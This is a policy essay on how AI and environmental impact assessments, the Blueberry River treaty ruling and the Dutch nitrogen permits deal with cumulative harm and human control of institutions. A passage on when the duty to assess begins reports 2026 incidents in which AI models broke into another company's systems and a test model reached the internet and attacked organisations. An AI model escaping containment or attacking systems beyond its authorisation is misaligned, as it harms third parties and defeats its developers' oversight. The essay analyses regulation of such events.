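| Who can contest | Clients can challenge the decision about them | Anyone can complain to the national authority | The regulator can investigate; firms that build on the model can complain | The state attorney general can sue |
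| Effects combined with other deployments | Not among the listed risk areas | Not among the required contents | Partly, across the uses of one model | No, only harm from a single incident |

### How Canada turns answers into duties

Canada's directive on automated decision-making is an internal government rule, not a statute. According to GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, it covers systems developed or bought by departments after April 2020 that make or support decisions about people's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether someone gets a visa or a benefit.

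A department completes a questionnaire when it starts to design the system and again before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels, from Level I (little or no impact, up to 25%) to Level IV (very high impact, 76% or more).

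A system that scores 90 risk points, or 53%, is at Level III. It stays there if the department has 61 mitigation points, but one more point takes the mitigation score past 80%, which cuts the risk score to 76.5 points, or 45%, and moves the system down to Level II. The 2024 text of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV but lets the software decide alone at Level II. A Level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs it from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration. From Level II upwards, the department must have outside experts review the system and publish at least a summary of their findings.

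The directive is stronger than NEPA in one respect, because a high score brings duties, such as keeping a person in charge of the decision. But the department that must meet those duties also assigns the score. The guidance tells staff who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. On the risk questions, a department that has never investigated a possible harm can therefore have fewer duties than one that investigated and found it.

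The risk questions cover a system's effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, and whether those effects are lasting or reversible. None of the listed areas covers effects that arise in combination with other systems. Forty departments could each automate a small share of their decisions and truthfully report little or no impact. The directive's stated aim is wider than these questions and includes reducing risks to Canadian society.

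Publication partly makes up for the gap, because all departments answer the same questions and post the results on the same portal, where an auditor or a university could add them up. Nobody kept a comparable list of the 400 pipes around the invented lake. The portal would be more useful if it also recorded how many people used to make each kind of decision and how many still could.

### Europe's postponed rights assessment

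Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, but it does not bind anyone yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the delay by citing the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory bodies.

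The duty will fall on public bodies, on private companies that provide public services, and on firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The law firm's marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists six required contents:

- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- the period and frequency of use
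- the groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- the arrangements for human oversight
- the steps to take if the harm occurs

In the previous section's example, each of a ministry's 50 benefits offices left two posts empty with every upgrade of its drafting software. Every office could provide all six items and truthfully write that a caseworker checks each draft. The list would not require an office to mention the empty posts, or that the other 49 offices had done the same. Although the assessment protects claimants from a bad decision, it does not protect the ministry's ability to decide claims without the software, because no individual claimant has a right to that.

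Article 27 also lets an organisation reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases. If the first office completed one, the other 49 could rely on it. This saves effort, as a programmatic statement does, but the assessment would describe only that office, not the whole ministry.

The transition rules also create a problem with the baseline. Orrick notes that systems already on the market in December 2027 fall under the new duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An office that started to automate in 2026 could therefore write its first assessment four years later, when many of its caseworkers have left and the smaller staff looks normal.

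The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, has to write a questionnaire to simplify these assessments. The Office could include a question about how many similar bodies use the same supplier, and the national authorities that receive the answers could then count the bodies that share one. Answering it would probably have to be voluntary, since the Act's list does not include it.

### Assessing the model instead of its use

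The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which thousands of firms build into their products. The Act identifies the most capable of these models mainly by the amount of computation used in training, and their providers must assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Digital Omnibus did not postpone these duties, as the law firm Steptoe points out, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

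Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a Code of Practice. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes its central commitments. Companies that sign it assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also send the AI Office a report on each model that describes how they have used it, for example to build or supervise other models. These commitments go well beyond NEPA on paper, but in practice each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

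Of the four instruments, this one comes closest to a cumulative effects analysis. A model's provider is connected to every firm that builds on the model, so one assessment can cover many deployments. The Code also lists interactions with other AI systems and the number of users among the sources of risk. But a provider's assessment does not cover its competitors' models, which may add to the same harm. Similarly, a company that sold pipes to farms around the lake could report on every pipe it had sold, but its report would leave out its competitors' pipes, which also harm the fish.

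The Code also defines loss of control too narrowly to include the harm that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Its definition covers people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people could gradually lose influence even if every model did exactly what its owner wanted. A provider could pass each test in the Code while its customers caused that loss of influence.

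California's Senate Bill 53 applies to large frontier developers, meaning companies with high revenue that train the most capable models. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. Pistillo notes that the law also expressly covers risk from a company's internal use of its own models, which the EU's Act does not explicitly mention.

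However, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. This excludes cumulative harm. If the lake's district had a law against any single discharge that killed more than 50 fish, all 400 pipes would be legal under it. The definition suits the events the bill was meant to address, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and it gives prosecutors something they can prove. But a developer could write an honest and thorough assessment under the law without considering what its products do to employment or public institutions over ten years.

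### What is known about compliance

Most of these duties are too new to have much of a record. Canada's is the oldest. In 2024 the *Tracking Automated Government Register*, a database that Joanna Redden of Western University and colleagues compiled from news reports and public documents, listed about 300 automated tools, nearly all of them in federal bodies. At the time, the government's portal held fewer than 20 assessments. Some of the other tools may not have needed one, because the directive exempts older systems and those that play no part in decisions about clients. But the public cannot tell from the portal which tools are exempt and which ones a department failed to assess.

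The same ambiguity appeared in New York City, where a local law requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the result. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices to job applicants. Since employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring to fall under the law, a missing audit may be a violation or a lawful judgment that none was needed. An audit of one employer's tool is narrower than an impact assessment, so the result does not transfer directly, but the problem of letting organizations decide whether a rule covers them does. This discretion is especially damaging when harm is cumulative, because nobody can estimate a total without knowing how many sources there are.

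Much of the evidence on how AI systems behave comes from people outside the companies. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published a test of the voting advice that four chatbots gave before a national election. In more than half of the cases, the chatbots ranked one of the same two parties first. Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist, wrote in *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows* that the findings appeared to reveal early violations of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, though a regulator might disagree. The method is more important here, because comparing several companies' products allowed the authority to detect a tendency that they shared. A company testing only its own chatbot might have found a modest bias without learning that voters who tried a competitor would get similar advice.

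### Scores that stand in for harm

Better compliance would not answer a more basic criticism. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) studied how other fields came to use impact assessments. They concluded that people construct an "impact" by deciding what to measure, who measures it and who can demand changes, rather than simply finding a harm and recording it. They warn that organisations assessing algorithms may choose measures that are convenient for them but remote from what people suffer. For example, a claimant might lose her home because the benefits software wrongly rejected her, but appear in the assessment only as part of a 2% error rate.

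Canada's scoring gives this criticism some support. The 16 questions about data are worth up to 55 points, while the 20 questions about impact are worth up to 52. A department can answer questions about security classification and data sources from its own files, but it would have to ask rejected applicants what happened to them afterward.

Environmental law also relies on measures that are remote from the harm. The lake's 10-tonne limit applies to phosphorus rather than fish deaths, and it works because scientists can measure how fish respond to phosphorus. Whether anyone has tested the connection between the measure and the harm therefore matters more than how remote the measure is. The Canadian percentages rest on weights that officials chose after consulting experts, which is weaker evidence than a measured relation between a dose and its effect.

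Metcalf and colleagues recommend that assessors develop their measures with the people affected and keep those measures as close to actual harm as possible. This is good advice in the case of the claimant who lost her home, because she knows things about the harm that the software's designers do not. It helps less with cumulative harm. She may know that nobody at her office could explain the refusal, but she has no way of knowing that half the country's caseworkers have gone. Assessors would need both her account and a national count of caseworkers.

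*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) examines the organisations that carry out the assessments. Only the company building a system has the information needed to assess it, so a regulator must leave the company some discretion and rely on its good faith. But the company's staff are also under pressure, above all to make a profit and avoid liability. A written warning about a possible harm may help the designers, but it may also help someone who later sues. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst expects these pressures to weaken, at least at first, the main purpose of an assessment, which is to make developers consider harm early enough to prevent it.

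Selbst still supports the assessments because they also create records from which lawmakers can learn how companies build these systems and what kinds of regulation might work. Lawmakers can learn from these records even if some companies do not comply fully, and habits of documentation may spread through the industry as professional norms change. This argument also partly answers Metcalf and colleagues, since a poor measure that regulators can inspect and improve is more useful than no record.

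This second purpose is well suited to cumulative harm. A regulator with a thousand assessments could notice that most name the same supplier, or that they all describe human oversight by staff whose numbers are falling. To do this, it would need comparable answers and someone whose job is to read them together. Canada's standard questionnaire provides comparable answers. Article 27 requires organisations to notify the authorities of their results but does not require those authorities to combine them.

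### When the duty to assess begins

Each of these instruments needs a starting point. Choosing one is fairly easy for a road or a mine, because the study harms no one and can be finished before the digging starts. AI developers, however, can cause damage while still testing. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 have turned this into a legal dispute.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. A few weeks after the incidents, the European Commission used its new powers for the first time to demand information from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin,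 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The office then sent both companies formal requests.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. But a spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has therefore not accused OpenAI or Anthropic of a breach.

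Lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because both incidents happened during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The dispute is over when a model enters service, which Pistillo argues can happen without a public release. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. Its preamble adds that a general-purpose model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the exclusion ends when employees start using the model for their work, which may be months before customers can. The Act does not say so outright,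 and Pistillo calls the question open.

Article 2(6) contains another exemption, for AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Here Pistillo borrows from environmental law, specifically REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. REACH treats work as scientific only if it is done under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Applied to AI, this distinction would exempt small, contained experiments but not a company that uses its best model to build the next one for sale. A test that ends with an agent inside another organisation's systems would also be hard to call controlled. The analogy is sensible, but a court would not have to accept it, since the AI Act doesn't refer to the chemicals rules on this point.

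Neither argument is certain to apply to the two incidents. If employees were already using the models, or customers had already bought access, the exclusion in Article 2(8) probably no longer applied. If the tests came first, it may still apply. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as planned trials outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape fits this definition poorly.

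The Commission could also rely on the duty to assess systemic risk across a model's whole life. A company that later sells a model in the EU would then have to answer for how it assessed the risks during development. This would cover most commercial models, but only after the fact, and it might miss a model that a company never released. California avoids part of the problem by explicitly covering internal use. Canada's directive, by contrast, excludes test environments, which causes little difficulty as long as benefits software cannot harm anyone during testing.

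For sudden harm, then, it is safest to assess a capable model early, before it gets access to tools or a network. Slow harm needs to be reassessed over time. Before the first of the 50 benefits offices installs its software, there is almost nothing to report, because all the caseworkers are still in their jobs. The figures become alarming only after several rounds of upgrades. Canada requires departments to review their assessments on a schedule as well as when a system changes. Article 27 requires an update only when the organisation itself considers one of the six listed items out of date, and an office could leave another two posts empty without changing any of those items.

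## Blueberry River: many lawful permits that together broke a treaty

An impact assessment can record cumulative harm without obliging anyone to stop it, but in 2021 a Canadian judge told a government to stop. The Blueberry River First Nations, an Indigenous community in northeastern British Columbia, had sued the province over the combined effect of the wells, roads, pipelines and clearcuts it had permitted. They did not have to show that any single permit was unlawful. In *Yahey v. British Columbia*, Justice Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia held that the permits had together infringed the community's treaty rights, which Canada's constitution protects.

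### The promise and the land

Blueberry's ancestors joined Treaty 8 in 1900, a year after other Indigenous peoples had signed it with the Crown (the Canadian state in its legal role). They kept the right to hunt, trap and fish, except on land the government later took up for settlement, mining, lumbering and other purposes. The Crown's negotiators also promised Blueberry's ancestors that they would be as free to hunt and fish as if they had never signed. An Alberta judge later observed that such a promise is easy to keep at first but gets harder as development increases.

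The claim covered about 38,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Switzerland. By January 2016 government records listed almost 20,000 oil and gas wells there. Roads, pipelines, power lines and seismic lines (strips that survey crews clear to look for oil and gas) averaged 4.79 kilometres per square kilometre, and reached 15.8 in places. Less than 14% of the area was still intact forest, compared with about 60% of the province.

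Industry, logging and farming had directly affected only 13% of the land, but 73% of the land lay within 250 metres of a disturbance in 2016, and 85% in 2018. Part of that increase may come from the later data, which also included trails and settlements. The province objected that including a 250-metre strip around each disturbance exaggerated the damage. Burke accepted the strips because government biologists themselves used strips of 250 to 500 metres when they studied caribou, which are affected well beyond the edge of a road or clearing.

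### When a right stops being meaningful

Canadian governments must consult a First Nation before a decision that could harm its rights. According to *The Regulation and Litigation of Cumulative Effects on Indigenous Rights*, by Duncanson, Sutherland and colleagues, courts have traditionally applied this duty to specific decisions and not to the combined effects of many projects. Blueberry instead claimed that these combined effects infringed the treaty. In 2005 the Supreme Court of Canada had said such a claim could arise if "no meaningful right to hunt" remained in a First Nation's traditional territory, but it had not needed to apply that test.

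The province argued that it had not yet taken up so much land that Blueberry had no meaningful rights left. Burke thought this threshold was too high, because a court that had to wait until a right was gone could do little to restore it. She also could not treat every interference as an infringement, since the treaty lets the government take up land. She asked instead whether Blueberry's rights, viewed as part of its way of life, had been "significantly or meaningfully diminished".

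The weight of the evidence depended on which test the court applied. The province had compiled a year-by-year list of members shooting moose and elk, fishing, picking berries and teaching their children. It added that about a quarter of moose hunts succeeded, the same share as in the 1960s. Burke accepted that members still hunted, but much of the hunting had moved to the edges of the territory or beyond it. Witnesses described a family trapline that loggers had almost entirely cleared, the smell of sour gas, and road monitors who turned back elders for not carrying a radio. When the chief said that 80% of his family's trapline no longer offered peaceful enjoyment, the province replied that 20% still did. Burke refused to decide the question by percentages. In her view, members' longer journeys to hunt showed how much the right mattered to them, not that it was intact.

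This test is hard to apply in advance. Burke concluded that the territory had passed a tipping point, but she gave no figure for it, so no official could have calculated which permit would cross it. She also relied on only seven Blueberry witnesses, and the province complained that they did not include some of the most successful hunters. Their accounts were convincing mainly because they matched the government's own maps and the decline in wildlife.

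### How a baseline shifts

A permit office can lose track of how much the land has changed, just as a generation that never knew the earlier landscape can. Nelson (2025), in *Conceptualization*, warns that deciding what matters case by case "invites shifting baselines". Suppose an office approves 200 projects, each of which disturbs 0.5% of the land that is still undisturbed. The office could accurately record each loss as half a percent, and the last project would disturb less land than the first, but only 37% of the original undisturbed land would be left.

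Some witnesses in the Blueberry case remembered earlier conditions. Jerry Davis and Kayden Pyle each shot their first moose at about the same age and in roughly the same area, more than 55 years apart. The province pointed to this similarity, but Burke replied that it ended there, because Davis described the land he once knew as "destroyed". Pyle could not have made that comparison from his own memory. The court also had historical records of the treaty negotiations and a study of Blueberry's hunting from around 1980.

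Burke's baseline was the way of life that the Crown had promised not to interfere with, which could include paid jobs and some industry. She did not use the landscape of 1900; the Supreme Court of Canada had already ruled that Treaty 8 did not guarantee nineteenth-century patterns of land use. Because her baseline described what people must be able to do, it could allow for change without moving every time the province issued a permit.

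The province also suggested that young people were simply less interested in hunting. Burke thought it more likely that they lost interest after watching their relatives search for animals and find none. She had little evidence for this beyond Davis's testimony, but her reasoning is relevant to the problem raised in *Memetic Capture*, that a loss can change the preferences people would use to judge it. A court can ask what changed those preferences before accepting them as proof that people don't mind the loss.

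### Causation without dividing the blame

The province argued that wolves, forest fires and climate change might explain the decline in wildlife, and that a correlation with industry proved nothing. Burke answered that a civil court does not need scientific certainty. Blueberry had to show that the province's actions, including its permits, had more likely than not caused or contributed to the infringement. Burke found that industrial and other human disturbance was the likely cause of the fall in moose numbers in the central part of the area, and a significant cause of the fall in caribou.

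Burke didn't have to divide the blame among hundreds of projects, because the province had authorised the development. In the invented lake example, this would be like the residents suing an authority that licensed all 400 pipes instead of the 400 owners. The province also held much of the relevant data, and a court may draw conclusions against a party that fails to answer the evidence. But Burke added that causation in cumulative cases was a new legal issue that the parties had not fully argued, so other courts may handle it differently.

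### Nobody to tell

Much of the judgment concerns the permitting system. The energy ministry sold drilling rights on the understanding that a sale disturbed no land, and that the Oil and Gas Commission would consider treaty rights when a company applied to build. The commission took a sale as a signal that the government wanted the area developed. The Supreme Court of British Columbia found that this left Blueberry's rights unprotected. The commission had never refused a permit because of its effects on those rights. An official who wanted to refuse one for that reason had to ask a superior, because such a refusal counted as "unusual". If development passed one of the commission's warning levels, the company had to report more but did not have to stop.

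Forestry officials had noticed that logging was concentrated in the core of the region, which had 56% of the harvestable land but 87% of the past harvest. They asked companies to log elsewhere, but the companies did not. One official testified that he could not refuse a permit for that reason. In 2011 the Forest Practices Board, a provincial watchdog, had warned that there was "no one to tell" about cumulative effects, because nobody was responsible for deciding what to do about them. The province responded with a framework for assessing such effects, but the framework set no limits on development. By 2020 the province had finished one of the first four assessments, on grizzly bears.

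Burke held that the province's lack of an effective way to manage the permits' combined effects was itself a breach of its duties. This goes further than NEPA, which requires only a study of such effects.

### What the remedy changed

Blueberry did not ask the court to cancel existing permits. Burke declared that the province could no longer authorise activities that unjustifiably infringed the treaty, but suspended this declaration for six months. She also required both sides to negotiate enforceable ways to manage cumulative effects. She preferred declarations to an injunction because they let a government choose how to comply.

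The negotiations took much longer than six months. Williams reported in *British Columbia reaches deal with First Nations in Canada's Montney shale play* that new well licences in the province's part of the Montney, a vast gas-bearing formation, were frozen from the judgment in June 2021 until the two sides announced an agreement in January 2023. Companies had partly prepared for the freeze. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Agreement with BC aside, 1000s of gas wells await Blueberry River* says they responded to the lawsuit with a surge of proposals, which the province approved well before the court ruled.

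The agreement restricts new oil and gas disturbance to 750 hectares a year and protects more than 650,000 hectares, about 17% of the claim area, from resource development. It does not limit gas production or activity on land that is already disturbed (BOE Report, 2023). It also includes a restoration fund of 200 million Canadian dollars and lets companies deduct restoration costs from the royalties they owe, according to Fasken's *BC Agreement with Blueberry River and Other Nations Reopen Land to Development* (2023). The Oil and Gas Commission had estimated that restoring the seismic lines across the northeast would cost about 500 million dollars. The province considers such land restored only after 35 years on high ground and at least 100 years in wet lowlands.

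The cap limits new disturbance from all companies combined, which the old system did not do, but it restricts how fast the damage grows rather than the total damage. For the invented lake, a comparable rule would allow a few new pipes each year. The total burden falls only if restoration outpaces new disturbance. According to Bennett Jones' *Blueberry River First Nation Treaty 8 First Nations and Province of BC*, the aim was to cut new disturbance by about half from the years before the judgment. The limit is therefore based on past rates of development, whereas a critical load, the measure behind the Dutch nitrogen permits, is based on what an ecosystem can bear.

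Hectares are also an incomplete measure of disturbance. A single square clearing of 750 hectares puts about 1,040 hectares, including the clearing itself, within 250 metres of a disturbance. The same 750 hectares would make 750 kilometres of road ten metres wide, which in untouched country could put more than 38,000 hectares within that distance. The Government of British Columbia's *Blueberry River First Nations Implementation Agreement Regulation* (2023) sensibly provides for caps on length as well as area.

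The disputes since then have been about who may relax the limits. In 2024 the province announced a three-year trial of new planning rules in the Gundy area. The Government of British Columbia (2024) said that the plan limited any development beyond what was considered in planning. Judy Desjarlais, Blueberry's chief at the time, signed the plan and called it responsible development. According to Energeticcity.ca, Blueberry's council later contested the plan, saying that it had removed the caps on new disturbance from a critical cultural area and left the area open to "potentially unlimited" drilling. The council also counted 1,238 approvals in its claim area between 2023 and 2025, nearly 70% of all those in the northeast. That count shows where the industry is working, but not whether it kept within the caps, which limit disturbance of land rather than the number of permits.

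CJDC-TV's *Blueberry River First Nations grants new disturbance cap permits to Petronas* reports that the same council let Petronas exceed a cap as part of six development permits, but rejected two other permits after trapline holders raised concerns. Under the old system, the commission could approve a project even if those trapline holders objected.

The freeze was the clearest harm to industry. The agreement gave companies less new land but a more predictable way to get permits, and the chief executive of the gas producer Tourmaline welcomed it in the Government of British Columbia's *Watch the Province and Blueberry River First Nations reach an agreement*. Companies elsewhere face more uncertainty, because other First Nations had filed similar claims in Alberta, Saskatchewan and Ontario by 2023, and Duncanson and colleagues, who write from the industry's side, could not say whether courts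 there would follow Burke.

### A right to meaningful control

Burke's test is based on what people can still do, so a similar test could apply to AI without anyone tracing the loss to a particular system. In the benefits ministry example, where each software upgrade leaves more caseworker posts empty, a court could ask whether the staff can still handle the normal number of claims if the software fails, explain a refusal to the person refused, and apply new rules from parliament. Once half the caseworkers have gone, the staff can't handle that many claims without the software, whichever upgrade or supplier was responsible.

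The ministry might defend itself as the province did, by listing claims that caseworkers had decided unaided. A short list would be enough if the test were whether any human control remained. Under a test of meaningful control, the court would also ask how many claims were on the list, how difficult they were, and whether staff could decide everyone else's claims unaided too. The baseline would need to be set early, while experienced caseworkers can still show what the ministry can do without the software.

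However, Blueberry enforced a specific promise, and the public has no treaty promising that people will keep control of their institutions. People do have rights to vote and to a fair hearing, but these rights can remain in law while people's influence shrinks. A judge who read a right to meaningful control into them would be creating much of the promise as well as enforcing it. It would be safer for a legislature to write the promise, for example by requiring that, within a month of a software failure, the ministry be able to decide every claim without the software.

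Blueberry was also an identifiable holder of the right, with a council that could sue, negotiate and grant exemptions. For AI, Smuha's proposal to let any member of society go to court would settle who could sue, but not who could accept a compromise on the public's behalf. The obvious candidate is the legislature, which may itself want faster automation.

The evidence would also be harder to collect for AI. Blueberry's atlas of the damage drew almost entirely on provincial data, which existed because companies needed permits, and experts could check the data against satellite images. Consultants still later needed about a year to combine the records of separate departments. A firm that adopts an AI assistant leaves no permit records, and satellite images wouldn't show the result. There would also be no obvious defendant, since the state could say it had never authorised the firm's decision.

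These obstacles are smallest where the state itself uses AI. The benefits ministry buys the software, decides which posts to leave empty and keeps the staffing records, so a statute that added a specific promise and named someone to enforce it would provide most of what Blueberry had. The test would be much less useful in private employment or culture, where Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to lose influence.

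Even a good claim might come too late. Blueberry warned the commission of a tipping point in 2012, sued in 2015 and won in 2021. During the case it asked the court to pause some of the development, and judges refused in 2015 and 2017. Caseworkers who left during a six-year lawsuit would be hard to bring back, so a right to meaningful control would need a rule that halts further cuts while the court decides.

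## The Dutch nitrogen permits: a shared limit and mitigation that had not happened yet

Justice Burke found that development on Blueberry's land had passed a tipping point, but she could not quantify it. Dutch officials have a numerical threshold for each protected habitat that is sensitive to nitrogen, and EU law bars them from approving a new barn or road unless they are certain that it will not harm such a site. From 2015 to 2019, they approved many projects by relying on pollution cuts that the government had planned but not yet made. The courts ended this practice in 2019, and in December 2026 the government was still trying to restart permitting.

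### How nitrogen reaches a bog

Nitrogen gas, which makes up most of the air, is harmless, but two kinds of nitrogen compounds cause damage. Traffic, industry and building machinery emit nitrogen oxides, while manure and fertiliser give off ammonia. The wind carries both until they settle on soil and plants, a process called deposition. The compounds acidify and over-fertilise the soil, so plants that depend on nutrient-poor soil die out, followed by the animals that live on them.

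Half of the ammonia lands within about 100 kilometres of its source, and half of the nitrogen oxides within about 350, according to the district court in The Hague, Rechtbank Den Haag (2025). A single bog therefore receives nitrogen from many farms, roads and factories, some of them abroad. Dutch ammonia emissions fell by 65% between 1990 and 2021, and nitrogen oxide emissions by 57%, but many habitats still receive more nitrogen than they can tolerate. In *Cooperatie Mobilisation for the Environment and Vereniging Leefmilieu*, an opinion for the EU's Court of Justice, Kokott (2018) counted 118 overloaded sites among the country's 162.

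A habitat's critical load is the amount of a pollutant it can receive each year without significant damage. Researchers estimate it for nitrogen by adding nitrogen to test plots, comparing sites that receive different amounts of it, and modelling the soil. Experts under the UN Economic Commission for Europe agree on common principles and revise them about every ten years. Dutch scientists use these principles to set a value for each habitat type. At the latest revision, in 2022, the experts concluded that much of Europe's nature was more sensitive than they had thought, partly because nitrogen accumulates.

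Dutch critical loads now range from 429 to 2,399 moles of nitrogen per hectare per year, or about 6 kilograms for the most sensitive habitats and 34 for the least sensitive. When deposition exceeds a habitat's critical load, scientists can no longer rule out damage, but the excess alone does not prove it.

### Seven grams per hectare

Article 6(3) of the Habitats Directive, the EU's main law on protected nature, requires an assessment of any project likely to significantly affect a protected site, "either individually or in combination with other plans or projects". Authorities may approve the project only if they are certain that it will leave the site's ecological character intact. NEPA allowed an office to report that a new pipe would help to kill the fish and then permit it. Article 6(3) would normally require the office to refuse the permit after such a finding, or if there were serious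 doubt about whether the pipe would harm the site.

Suppose that a heath has a critical load of 1,000 moles of nitrogen per hectare per year and already receives 1,600. A dairy farmer wants a larger barn that would add 0.5 moles, or 7 grams. On its own the barn looks harmless, because it would raise the load by only 0.03% and no botanist could detect the effect. But 200 such projects would add 100 moles to a heath that is already 600 moles over its critical load. When the office considers the barn together with other sources of nitrogen, it cannot easily be certain that the barn is harmless, because the combined load may already be doing damage.

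On a heath that received only 600 moles, the same barn would probably pass, as long as other projects had not used up the remaining 400. On the overloaded heath, the farmer could commission a detailed study to show that the vegetation there would not suffer, or cut 0.5 moles elsewhere, for example by filtering the air from an older barn. Article 6(4) also allows harmful projects, but only if there is no alternative, an overriding public interest requires the project and the state compensates for the damage. A barn could hardly meet those conditions, though a sea dike might.

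### Permits backed by future reductions

In 2015 the Dutch government introduced a national programme to restore overloaded sites while making room for new activity. It included cleaner barns, different animal feed and low-emission ways of spreading fertiliser, as well as work on the sites themselves, such as raising the water level. Officials calculated how far these measures and other expected trends would reduce deposition, then made part of the reduction available to new projects as "room for deposition". They carried out one large assessment for the whole programme, which a farmer applying for a permit could cite instead of commissioning a separate study.

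The smallest contributions needed no permit at all:

| Nitrogen added per hectare per year | What the programme required |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 moles | Nothing |
| 0.05 to 1 mole | No permit, but a report in some cases |
| More than 1 mole | A permit, with room from the site's budget for any increase |

These exemptions were better designed than the 100-kilogram rule at the invented lake because the limit for each source tightened as the shared budget ran out. According to the EU Court of Justice's *Coöperatie Mobilisation for the Environment e.a* (2018), the limit fell from 1 mole to 0.05 once 5% or less of the room reserved for small projects was left on any sensitive hectare. If it had stayed at 1 mole, 100 projects that each added 0.9 moles to the same hectare would have used up a fifth of the critical load of the most sensitive habitats.

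The weakness was that officials based the budget on reductions they expected. If they expected measures to cut the load on the heath from 1,600 to 1,500 moles over six years, they might give half of the reduction to new projects, such as barns, and still expect to end at 1,550. But if the measures cut only 30 moles, the new projects would push the load up to 1,620. Even if the measures eventually achieved the full reduction, the barns could come first, because the programme allowed officials to hand out up to 60% of the budget in the first three years. On this heath, that would be 30 moles, perhaps before any reduction had happened.

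The officials had taken precautions. They calculated that the new measures would keep 13.4 kilotonnes of ammonia a year out of the air by 2020, but relied on only 6.4, leaving more than half as a safety margin. They also monitored deposition and could add measures or reduce the room for new deposition if results disappointed. The margin would protect heaths if the measures worked less well than expected on average, but it would not help a heath where nobody had carried them out.

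### What the judges refused to count

An environmental group challenged six permits for livestock farms near raised bogs in the southern Netherlands. According to slides on the case from EUFJE, an association of European environmental judges, an expert report found it uncertain which measures the authorities would carry out, when, and with what results. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, asked the Court of Justice whether the permits could rest on such measures.

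In November 2018, the Court of Justice accepted in principle that many projects could be assessed together, an approach that Kokott had also welcomed. It also accepted exemptions for small contributions if the national court was satisfied that the exempt projects would not harm the sites. But an assessment could not include a measure whose expected benefits were "not certain at the time of that assessment", as Landmark Chambers' *CJEU gives judgment in habitats nitrogen deposition case* records. This applied both to the programme's own measures and to reductions that officials expected to happen anyway.

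On 29 May 2019 the Council of State found that the programme failed this test. The law firm Stibbe's *The impact of the Division’s PAN decision* explains that the authorities had not yet carried out some restoration measures and had not sufficiently specified others. Measures to cut emissions had not yet taken effect. Officials also could not establish the benefits for each hectare, although the Dutch system calculates deposition at that scale. A lower national average did not guarantee a reduction at any particular bog.

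A barn starts to emit nitrogen as soon as the cows move in, while the reduction meant to offset its emissions is still a forecast. Monitoring can show that the forecast was wrong, but by then the barn has been built and its owner has a permit.

The judges also objected to counting one reduction twice. Articles 6(1) and 6(2) already oblige the state to conserve the sites and stop them deteriorating. If nitrogen deposition on the heath has to fall from 1,600 moles towards 1,000, and the state buys out a farm that deposits 10, those 10 moles are part of the reduction it already has to make. If it gave them to a new barn, it would have spent public money and left deposition at 1,600. Only a reduction beyond what recovery requires can make room for new pollution. Dutch lawyers call this the additionality requirement, and it would have been a problem for the programme even if every measure had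 worked on schedule.

### Seven years of repairs

Permits that could no longer be appealed remained valid after the ruling. New applications and permits still open to appeal needed a fresh assessment, and the exemptions ended. According to Stibbe, more than 3,300 activities registered under the exemption still needed official approval. Their owners had followed the rules in force at the time. In November 2026, more than seven years after the ruling, the government still listed these owners among the people it hoped to help.

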